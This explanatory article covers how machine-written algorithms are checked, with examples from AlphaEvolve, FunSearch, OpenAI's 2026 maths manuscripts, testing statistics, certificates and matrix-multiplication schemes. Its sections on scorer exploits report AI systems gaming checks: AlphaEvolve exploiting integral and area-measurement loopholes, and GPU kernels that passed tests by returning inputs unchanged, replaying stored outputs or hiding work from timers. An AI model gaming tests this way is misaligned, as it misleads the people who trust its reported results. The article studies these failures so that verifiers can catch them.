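# Verifying and explaining algorithms written by generative models

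## What is a machine-written algorithm, and why is it hard to check?

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions for turning an input into an output, such as long division or the rule a data centre uses to assign jobs to its computers. For most of the history of computing, people worked out these instructions. Generative models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do this too. A machine-written algorithm is one whose steps such a model produced, either as code or as a mathematical description. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of a system of the same name, includes a small one that multiplies two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Others fill long research papers written without human involvement.

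### How models produce algorithms

The simplest way to get an algorithm from a model is to describe in ordinary language what the program should do. The model returns code, and the person may run it a few times, ask for changes and start using it. Coding agents, which are models that can operate a computer, also run the program themselves, read the error messages and revise the code.

A search loop can succeed even though most of the programs the model proposes are mediocre. The model proposes many programs, and a second program, the scorer, grades each one so that the loop can keep the best. The forerunner of today's systems was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch*, describes the design as pairing a language model that the researchers do not trust with a fast check that they do. Fawzi, a researcher at ENS Lyon, worked on the system with the company.

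The main demonstration of FunSearch was on the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many lists of n digits as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so that no three lists form an arithmetic progression modulo 3 (where 2 + 1 gives 0). With n = 4, this is equivalent to finding how many of the 81 cards in the game SET can lie on the table without containing a set, which is 20. With n = 8, there are 6,561 lists and about seven million forbidden triples, and the largest known collection before FunSearch had 496 lists.

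The researchers wrote a fixed skeleton that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a progression. They had the model write only the short function that assigns the priorities, instead of asking it for a list of points. The skeleton returns a valid cap set whatever function the model supplies, though a bad function produces a smaller one. The search found a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8. Using a related construction, it also raised the best known growth rate of cap sets from about 2.217^n to 2.220^n.

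AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, runs the same kind of loop on whole programs:

1. A person writes the scorer, supplies one or more simple starting programs and usually adds some written advice about the problem.
2. A component called the prompt sampler picks some of the better-scoring programs so far and assembles them into a prompt.
3. Language models write altered versions of those programs. Google DeepMind used a fast model for breadth and a stronger one for fewer, better suggestions.
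4. The scorer runs each new version within a fixed time limit and gives it a number.
5. A database stores the programs with their scores, and the high scorers supply the material for the next round of prompts.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tests AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and compares it with its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch changed a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and drew millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve changes files of up to several hundred lines in any programming language, lets the scorer run for hours instead of minutes, and needs only thousands of samples.

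The researchers used it in two modes, which differ in how hard the results are to check. In search mode, each program in the population is itself a search method. It has a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. The researchers want the final object, such as a packing of spheres, a graph, or a function, and they can check it directly without examining the programs that found it. In generalizer mode, they want a program that solves the problem for every size n. The scorer can only test it on some sizes, so even a program with a perfect score remains untested on infinitely many others.

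A model can also present an algorithm in a paper. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, covering 73 of the manuscripts, and many of these present algorithms. One algorithm multiplies large n-by-n matrices in roughly n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Another solves Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n numbers add up to a target, in about 2^(0.49n) steps, compared with about 2^(0.5n) for the classical method. Such papers describe the algorithm in mathematical prose and give an argument that it is correct and fast. Running the algorithm may not help to check it, since some of these algorithms would be too slow at any realistic input size.

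### Correctness, cost and explanation

One can ask of any algorithm whether its answers are right, how much computation it needs, and why it works. The 48-multiplication scheme shows that answering one of these questions may not answer the others. The schoolbook method for four-by-four matrices uses 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that two-by-two matrices need only 7 instead of 8, and using his method at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the four-by-four case. One can check the newer scheme with algebra by writing out its 48 products, combining them as it prescribes, and comparing each of the 16 entries with the definition of the matrix product. How much computation it needs is less clear, because the count of 48 leaves out the additions and the time a computer spends moving data. Someone who has confirmed all 16 entries and timed the program may still not know why 48 products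 are enough.

An algorithm is correct only relative to a specification, which states precisely what the algorithm must do but not how. For sorting, the specification states that the output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the same items as the input. The second requirement is easy to forget, and without it, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the specification, so it shows only whether the program is correct for that input. A proof is an argument that covers all inputs. Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave small gaps for an expert reader to fill. A formal proof has no gaps, because its author writes it in a language so exact that a program can check every step. Translating a statement or proof from ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalization.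 Proof assistants are software for writing and checking formal proofs, and Lean is the one most often mentioned in connection with AI. A small program within Lean, the kernel, alone determines whether a proof is accepted. Much more software around the kernel helps people find and write proofs, and Lean is designed to prevent mistakes in that software from letting a false proof through.

Georgiev and colleagues needed nearly all of these tools for one family of constructions. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and they wanted small ones in spaces whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such sets for many primes. A second system, Deep Think, worked out formulas for the sizes of the sets and gave proofs in prose. The researchers tested a formula against the actual sizes for several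 primes, and a match gave them some confidence in the proof. In three dimensions, a third system, AlphaProof, turned one of the prose proofs into a formal proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and AlphaProof could not handle it. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers had to check the proof themselves by reading it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

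No program can correctly report, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, meaning how their outputs depend on their inputs, not how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

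No checker can always tell whether a program sorts every list. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that takes a list, runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts the list by a reliable method. Q sorts every list if P finishes on x, but never reaches the sorting step if P runs forever. A checker that could always tell whether a program sorts every list could therefore be used on Q to find out whether P finishes on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every P and x, so such a checker cannot exist.

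This result rules out only a single method that works on all programs and always gives an answer. It is still possible to prove that one particular program is correct, and textbooks contain such proofs for the standard sorting methods. It is also possible to build a checker that sometimes gives up. The result does not apply to sufficiently simple programs. The 48-multiplication scheme, for example, has no loops and a fixed size, so algebra is enough to determine whether it is correct.

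The most important point for machine-written algorithms is that Rice's theorem is about a checker that receives only the program. Whoever writes a program can also supply a formal proof. Checking the steps of that proof is mechanical and far easier than finding it. The remaining obstacle is practical, since a person or a model still has to find the proof.

### Missing authors and the pull of the scorer

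People who review code usually ask the programmer what a loop was for, or read the comments and design notes, and then compare what the code does with what its author meant. A machine-written algorithm may have no such author. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper in its October release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. No mathematician followed the argument as it developed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, and the rest came with neither. These summaries are compressed accounts, not the reasoning itself, and the paper objects to calling them "reasoning traces". A reviewer could ask the model for its reasons, but its answer might not describe how it found the algorithm.

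In a search loop, a line of code can survive merely because the versions that contained it scored well. AlphaEvolve produced an improved procedure for discovering matrix multiplication algorithms through what Google DeepMind counted as 15 successive mutations, including changes to the optimizer, the starting values and the loss function. These changes need not follow a plan. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that the programs from search mode are hard to interpret.

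A person still writes the scorer and the advice in such a loop, and the advice matters a lot. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve was stuck on rather weak constructions until the researchers told it only what size was possible, and it then found much better ones at once. Users who knew the subject always got far better results than users who did not. Often, then, nobody can explain why a program has the steps it has, even though somebody knows what it is for.

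A loop of this kind improves whatever number the scorer returns, which may not be quite what the user cares about. Suppose one candidate program in ten thousand contains an error that the scorer misses and that raises the score. Someone who writes a single program will almost certainly not make that error. A search that draws a million candidates will produce about a hundred such programs and rank them above the correct ones. The best-scoring program from the search is therefore less trustworthy than a typical program with the same score would be. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in their scorers. The FunSearch skeleton for cap sets is one defence, because it prevents the model from producing an invalid set.

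### Volume: the release of October 2026

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 is the clearest case so far of a model producing output faster than people can read it. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the manuscripts report solutions or progress on 372 of them. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A mathematician who read one manuscript a week would need almost fourteen years to read them all, and a week is not long for the 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function.

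Formal proofs relieve some of this burden, though how much depends on whether one counts papers with any Lean code or only main results that have been formalized. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, estimates that around 45% of the papers have some Lean code. OpenAI's figure, given in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, is 300 main results in 719 manuscripts, or 42%. A paper's code may not cover its main claim, and in around 38 cases it does not even state the main theorem. For the rest of the collection, readers have only the prose, and OpenAI warns in the repository's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

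On 7 October, one day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus where a minus belonged, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and with it a construction on which two others depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs within four days of the release.

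The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only the errors that somebody had found by the next day, so they don't give an error rate. The error spread because papers in the collection build on one another. A 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers (whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions) relies on two other new papers from the same release, and four papers cite the one on the zeta function. A reader who wants to be sure of one result may therefore have to check several.

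A correct proof can also be very hard to understand. One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The main part of the proof is an algorithm, a fast procedure that converts instances of one problem into instances of another, and the repository includes a formal proof in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. He quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a leading complexity theorist who has worked towards this conjecture for many years. She found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and to get a clear statement of what one key component does, she asked another OpenAI model, which assembled it from passages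 throughout the paper. She had good reason to believe the theorem, but at that point she understood very little about why it holds.

### Which of these difficulties are new

Many of these difficulties also arise in work by people. Rice's theorem applies to programs no matter who wrote them. Programmers change jobs or forget what they meant, so the people who maintain old software often have no author to consult. Engineers tune products to benchmarks. Mathematicians publish mistakes and correct them, and Leech and colleagues call repairs like the 14 in October normal for research at the frontier. The need for specialist readers is also old. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, describes their correctness as "hard to establish without expert review", which would be just as true of a doctoral student's attempts.

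The new difficulty seems to be that readers can infer much less from a finished piece of work about how it was produced. Someone who writes a 60-page proof has usually spent months on it and had to understand a good deal to do so. Referees rely on this, perhaps more than they admit. They know the author's record, can send the author questions, and read most carefully where the argument looks strained. A manuscript that took three hours of computing provides little of this indirect evidence, and its prose may be equally fluent where the argument is sound and where it is broken. Writing a long proof also used to take far longer than reading one, so readers could keep up with the supply. Selection now happens on a larger scale too, since a person gaming a benchmark tries a handful of tricks, while a search loop tries thousands or millions of programs.

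Machine-written algorithms can be readable, which makes them easier to check. AlphaEvolve found a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres. By May 2025, the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind lists readable code among the rule's advantages because engineers can inspect and debug it.

Models can also write formal proofs in bulk. Human mathematicians have seldom formalized their papers because the work is slow and tedious, and ordinary journals have no counterpart to a release in which two in five papers come with Lean code. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. Three cases are too few to measure anything, but Lean's kernel can catch a wrong sign that a tired reader would miss.

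## What can tests establish?

Most machine-written code never gets a formal proof. Instead, someone runs it on some inputs and checks the results, and a search loop such as AlphaEvolve does much the same automatically. Each test checks only one input. How much many tests can show about untried inputs depends on how the tester chose the inputs and where the expected answers came from.

### Where the expected answers come from

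Suppose a model has written a sorting program. In an example test, a person writes down an input, such as 3, 1, 2, and the expected output, 1, 2, 3. A script then runs the program on that input and compares the result with the expected output. Such tests are easy to read, and they record what somebody wanted. Each one takes effort to write, so there are usually few of them, and they tend to cover cases the person already thought of.

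A property test checks something that must be true of every correct output, so the tester doesn't need to write out the expected answers. A script generates thousands of random inputs and checks the property for each one. For sorting, the property can be the whole specification, which is that the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input. For many other problems, only part of the specification is easy to check. For example, a script can quickly confirm that a delivery route visits every address, but not that the route is the shortest possible.

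The tester can also compare the program with a slow one that people trust. A program that tries every possible order of the addresses would take far too long for 30 addresses but is quick for eight, which have only 40,320 orders. A script generates small random cases, runs both programs on them and reports any difference. This can expose any kind of wrong answer, but only at sizes that the slow program can handle. It misses errors that appear only on large inputs, such as a total too big for the memory set aside for it.

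The trusted program may itself be wrong. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had five coding agents write tests for 106 problems from the programming contest site AtCoder. They ran the tests on 20,375 programs by human contestants that the site had accepted as correct, and took the expected answers from eight accepted programs per problem. One agent's tests flagged 729 programs whose output reproducibly differed from those answers. In 125 cases, a wider vote among accepted programs supported the flagged program's answer, so the researchers stopped counting it as faulty. All but two of these cases came from a single problem. Another 15 programs differed only by harmless rounding, which left 589 faulty programs. The five agents together found 906.

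A test also needs a legal input. If a problem guarantees a list of tasks without circular dependencies, failing on a circular list doesn't show that a program is wrong. The AtCoder audit dropped 1,094 suspect programs, more than it confirmed as faulty, because every input that broke them violated the problem's rules. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for code with formal proofs, prevented this mistake by having a model write a program that generates test inputs and requiring a formal proof that it generates only legal ones.

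Having a model write the expected answers as well saves the most work, but it is risky because an expected answer can contain the same mistake as the program. The test then passes even if its input triggers the fault. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examines test suites that language models wrote for model-written code. Even with inputs known to trigger the faults and a description of the intended behaviour, the corrected suites caught at most about 30% of the faults.

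### What ten thousand passes show

Suppose a program passes tests on n inputs drawn at random. If p is the probability that it fails on an input drawn in the same way, the chance of n passes is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above this bound, n tests would expose at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

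For 10,000 passes, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. A service that answers a million requests a day could still get 300 of them wrong.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. A function of one 32-bit number might give a wrong result for exactly one of the 4,294,967,296 possible values. The chance that 10,000 random tests include that value is about 2 in a million, so the function will almost certainly pass. The bound is still correct, since the failure rate on random inputs is far below 0.03%. But if the bad value is zero, ordinary users may enter it often, and an attacker who discovers it can send it every time.

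Georgiev and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem. They had AlphaEvolve write programs for a puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in every row and column of an n-by-n grid. They scored the programs only on perfect-square values of n. One program was optimal for every perfect square but unreliable for other values of n.

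Testers therefore add inputs that they expect to cause trouble, such as empty lists, repeated items and extreme values. In the AtCoder audit, Xie and colleagues also tried their tests on programs that the site had rejected. The official tests caught 93.6% of the programs with faulty logic. The agents' tests, at most 50 inputs per problem, came within 1.7 percentage points of that figure, while the same number of random inputs fell 10.9 points short. However, inputs chosen to cause trouble are not a random sample, so passing them gives no 3/n bound.

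The rule also assumes that the tests were not used to choose the program, but a search loop does use them that way. If a million candidates are each wrong on 0.1% of inputs, around 45 will pass 10,000 random tests, and each of those will appear to have a failure rate below 0.03%. The remedy is to draw new tests after the search ends. Any one of the 45 would almost certainly fail at least one of 10,000 new tests.

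### When testing amounts to a proof

If a program has few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all. A computer that runs the 32-bit function ten million times a second can test every value in about seven minutes and is certain to find the bad one. Random testing would need almost 13 billion draws, about three times the number of values, for a 95% chance of finding it. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as inputs get larger. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second.

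Mathematics can sometimes reduce a huge number of test cases to a manageable number. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions of the form "compare the items in positions i and j, and swap them if the larger one comes first". The positions never depend on the data. A network for 16 items has to handle 16! orderings, about 21 trillion. But according to a classical result called the 0-1 principle, a network that correctly sorts all 2^16 = 65,536 strings of 16 zeros and ones will correctly sort any 16 items.

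The proof starts with a network that fails on some list, outputting a larger value x before a smaller value y. Replacing every input value that is at least x with 1, and every other value with 0, never reverses the order of two values. It can make them equal, but then it does not matter whether the network swaps them. Every comparison therefore has the same effect as before, and the network outputs a 1 where x was and, further along, a 0 where y was. So a network that fails on some list also fails on some string of zeros and ones.

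The argument depends on the fixed form of the network. An ordinary program could contain a fault that occurs only when a < b and b < c. Meeting both conditions takes three different values, so no string of zeros and ones can trigger the fault, and the program could pass all 65,536 tests and still be wrong. Before relying on the principle, somebody has to read the code to establish that the program is a sorting network.

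Small sorting routines were also an early success for machine-written algorithms. In 2023, Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaDev in *Nature*. AlphaDev, which was not a language model, built programs one processor instruction at a time and learned by trial and error which instructions to choose. The researchers ran each candidate on a set of test sequences, compared the outputs with the correctly sorted sequences, and rewarded the system for correct answers and for short or fast code. Its routine for three items used 17 instructions where the best human version used 18, and its routine for five items used 42 instead of 46. The maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library, which much software depends on, adopted routines based on these results.

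Tests can fully establish whether a program this small is correct. If a routine only compares and copies its inputs, its behaviour depends only on how those inputs rank against one another. Counting ties, three items have 13 possible rankings and five items have 541. Testing one list for each ranking therefore covers every list of that length.

A correct routine can contain a fragment that fails when tested by itself. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items saves an instruction by taking the smaller of two values where the human version takes the smallest of three. This is safe only because an earlier step has already put two of the three in order. A test of that fragment alone, on arbitrary inputs, would report an error.

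### How searches exploit their scorers

Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's use of loopholes in their scorers the "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they tried, the scorer had to calculate integrals, the areas under curves. Computers usually estimate an integral by sampling the curve at a limited number of points, which works well for smooth curves. But AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually found a highly irregular one for which the estimate was badly wrong in its favour, producing an impossibly high score. For similar problems, the researchers allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals and leave no room for irregular behaviour between the sample points.

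A subtler failure occurred when AlphaEvolve searched for the fewest triangles a large network can contain, given the share of its pairs of points that are connected. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks at a time. The scorer plotted each as a dot, with connection density on one axis and triangle density on the other, then joined the dots with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area meant a better score. The true minimum is a curve with several upward bulges, so a straight line between two achievable dots can pass below it, through combinations of densities that no network has. AlphaEvolve placed its dots so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its score beat the true optimum.

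The researchers could recognise this as an error because mathematicians had already proved the optimum. On an open problem, they might have mistaken the same score for a discovery. They fixed the scorer using a proven limit on how steeply the true curve can rise. From each dot they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and they scored the area below all of these lines. That area always contains the area under the true curve, so no arrangement of dots can score better than the true curve. With the new scorer, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct solution.

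Rounding errors can also let a wrong answer pass a test, because computers normally store fractions with limited precision. For one problem, the researchers used both a fast scorer that rounded numbers and a slower, more reliable one that calculated with exact fractions. In another problem, the goal was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width so that each touched all the others. Nearly parallel cylinders could have passed because of numerical errors, so the scorer required every contact to lie inside a cube of side 100.

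The same thing happens in benchmarks for code. KernelBench gives a model 250 tasks in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and asks for faster GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. One task is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the dimensions used in the test. KernelBench draws its test inputs from between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing, so the kernel passed, with a recorded speedup of 374 times.

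More random inputs between 0 and 1 would not have exposed the trick, because none would be negative. Inputs of other dimensions would not have exposed it either, because the kernel ran a correct ReLU on those. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions and changed the values. They ran each kernel on the original inputs, on the same inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on the inputs with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs caught the most failures. On the 100 simplest tasks, these tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. Over all tasks, the average fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch, but most of that drop came from timing the kernels against a fairer baseline.

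Even the stricter tests missed some tricks. Two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that still appeared faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. The researchers examined these six by hand and judged that four exploited the tests. They then had models write the kernels again from instructions that left out the test inputs, and none of the four tricks still worked.

Exploits are common when models optimise for speed. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for GPU kernels, automatic checks rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions as exploits. The most common trick was to calculate with lower precision than the task required and convert the result back at the end. Some kernels stored the correct outputs during the correctness check and replayed them during the timing. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that in 82 of 250 cases, a model in training wrote kernels that moved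 work where the timer did not measure it. The apparent overall speedup was 18 times.

### How often code that passes is wrong

Faulty code can also pass tests without exploiting them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A coding agent writes a patch for each problem, and the project's tests determine whether it counts as solved. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. About 20% of the patches (2,184) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

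Some of the original tests never ran the code that a patch affected. Others ran it on inputs that could not reveal the fault. One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches did not. The only test used the password "secret", which is already text, so all 25 passed. A tool that measures which lines the tests run would not have detected this gap. To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests that rejected them.

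The 20% figure may be somewhat too high. Language models wrote the new tests, and a test can reject a correct patch that solves the problem in an unexpected way. The researchers tried to prevent this by rewriting tests that relied on details of the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message. They also relaxed tests that rejected patches equivalent to the reference, but a majority vote of three models decided which patches were equivalent. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the benchmark, improved the tests for only ten of the 500 problems and lowered the same agent's score by one point. The measured error rate evidently depends a lot on how thorough and how strict the added tests are.

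Tests from programming contests seem to miss fewer faults. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) looks at model-written corrections to faulty programs, using tests from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. It took a sample of 216 corrections that passed these tests but differed from the reference solution, and submitted them to the full judge of the website LeetCode, which rejected four (1.85%). With so few rejections, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to nearly 5%, and another measurement that the paper cites put it at 6.5%.

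One likely reason for the difference is that developers wrote the SWE-bench tests to check one particular fix, while contest organisers write tests to eliminate the many different wrong solutions they expect. Even so, the 906 faulty programs in the AtCoder audit, all written by people, make up 4.4% of those that Xie and colleagues examined. The real share is probably higher, because the researchers did not replace the illegal tests they threw out.

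## When can an answer be checked without trusting the algorithm?

Checking one answer is easier than testing the algorithm that produced it, because testers have to judge the algorithm on inputs that nobody has tried. For some tasks, a short program can confirm the answer no matter how the algorithm found it.

### Certificates and program checking

Suppose a program reports that 8,633 is not prime. If it also returns the factors 89 and 97, one multiplication confirms the report. The factors are a certificate, extra output that lets a simple program confirm one particular answer.

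A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate that can be used to check it. Suppose the task is to decide whether a group of people can be split into two teams with no rivals on the same team. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the list of teams. If the answer is no, the certificate can be a ring of an odd number of people, each a rival of the next. Teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. One of these certificates always exists, so a correct program can always supply one. Kurt Mehlhorn and his colleagues built many certifying algorithms into LEDA, a software library.

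Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan showed in 1989 that a checker can sometimes do without a certificate by running the untrusted program on other inputs. One of their examples is deciding whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose the program reports that they differ. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, renames the points of the chosen network at random, and runs the program to compare the result with G. If G and H differ, a correct program will report a match exactly when the coin chose G. If they are the same, the renamed copy doesn't reveal which network the coin chose, so the program's answer agrees with the coin only half the time. A false report that they differ therefore passes 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million (1/2^20).

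### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds used random choices in the 1970s to check matrix multiplication. Suppose a program receives two n-by-n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n^3 multiplications. Freivalds' check has three steps:

1. Fill a column vector r with n random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
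2. Compute Br, then multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr and accept C only if the two vectors are equal.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about n^2 multiplications, so one round takes about 3n^2. For n = 10,000, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes a trillion.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program's output C has 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the check rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both vectors are (19, 43), so the check misses the error.

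A wrong matrix C passes each round with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. C can pass only if row i of D multiplied by the random vector r gives zero. That sum is d times the j-th digit of r, plus terms that do not involve this digit. Whatever the other digits are, changing the j-th digit from 0 to 1 changes the sum by d, so at most one of the two choices gives zero. Twenty independent rounds reduce the chance of accepting a wrong matrix to at most about one in a million.

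Unlike the 3/n bound from random testing, this guarantee holds for every pair of matrices, even one an attacker chose, because the only randomness is in the digits the checker draws. But the checker must draw them after the program has returned C. If a scorer used the same 20 vectors every time, a search loop could find programs that are right only for those vectors. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, the checker has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss small errors.

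### Checking a whole algorithm with algebra

Some algorithms are simple enough to check once for all inputs. Strassen's method for two-by-two matrices is one of them. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write its seven products as follows, where a12 is the entry of A in row 1 and column 2:

- p1 = a11 (b12 − b22)
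- p2 = (a11 + a12) b22
- p3 = (a21 + a22) b11
- p4 = (a12 − a22) (b21 + b22)
- p5 = (a11 + a22) (b11 + b22)
- p6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- p7 = (a21 − a11) (b11 + b12)

The entries of the product matrix are then:

- c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6
- c12 = p2 + p1
- c21 = p6 + p3
- c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3

Expanding c12 gives a11b12 − a11b22 + a11b22 + a12b22. The middle terms cancel and leave a11b12 + a12b22, which is the definition of c12.

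To check any scheme of this form, one compares coefficients. In product number s, let u_s(i,j) be the coefficient of a_ij in the left factor and v_s(k,l) the coefficient of b_kl in the right factor. Let w_s(m,q) be the coefficient of product s in the formula for c_mq. After expansion, a_ij b_kl appears in c_mq with the coefficient

Σ_s u_s(i,j) · v_s(k,l) · w_s(m,q).

The scheme is correct if this sum is 1 whenever i = m, j = k and l = q, and 0 otherwise. There are n^2 choices for each of the entries of A, B and C, so there are n^6 equations, or 64 for two-by-two matrices and 4,096 for four-by-four.

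Two of Strassen's 64 equations show how this works. The term a12b21 belongs in c11, so its sum must be 1. Only p4 contains both a12 and b21. Both have coefficient 1 there, and c11 adds p4, so the sum is 1. The term a22b22 does not belong in c11, so its sum must be 0. It occurs in p5 with coefficient 1 and in p4 with coefficient −1, and c11 adds both products, so the sum is 0. The other 62 equations are just as easy to check.

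Testing can also prove a scheme correct. A scheme of this form is correct for all matrices if it is correct for every pair of matrices that each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For four-by-four matrices there are 16 × 16 = 256 such pairs, and comparing the 16 output entries for each pair amounts to checking the 4,096 equations. As with sorting networks, someone must first show that the program has the required form.

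The equations also guarantee that the scheme works when the entries are themselves matrices, whose products usually depend on their order. Every product has entries of A on the left and entries of B on the right, so checking the equations never requires swapping them. A program can therefore apply the scheme to large matrices by cutting them into blocks, then cutting the blocks again. Google DeepMind notes that other methods for four-by-four matrices use fewer than 49 multiplications but lack this form, so they do not work on blocks.

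### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying four-by-four complex matrices uses 48 products and has to satisfy the same 4,096 equations. To find it, AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that started from random coefficients and adjusted them to reduce the error. Such a program normally ends with numbers like 0.4999998, which satisfy the equations only approximately, so Google DeepMind rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number during scoring. Google DeepMind's *Results of AlphaEvolve* (2025) provides the coefficients and code that checks them, so readers can verify the scheme without trusting AlphaEvolve or the search program it wrote.

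Google DeepMind presented the scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in this setting after 56 years. The claim to be first is doubtful, because Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in a journal issue dated November 2024, as Dumas and colleagues point out. In 2022, Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a scheme with an even lower count, 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

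AlphaEvolve's original scheme uses the imaginary unit i, even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Dumas and colleagues removed i within weeks. For any invertible matrices U, V and W, the product of U⁻¹AV and V⁻¹BW is U⁻¹(AB)W, because V and V⁻¹ cancel. Applying a scheme to these altered matrices and then undoing the change gives a new scheme with the same number of multiplications. They found a choice of U, V and W that leaves only rational coefficients. No such change removes the complex numbers from Kaporin's scheme.

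| Scheme for four-by-four matrices | Year | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method, used twice | 1969 | 49 | all number systems |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 |
| Kaporin | 2024 | 48 | complex numbers |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues | 2025 | 48 | rational, real and complex numbers |

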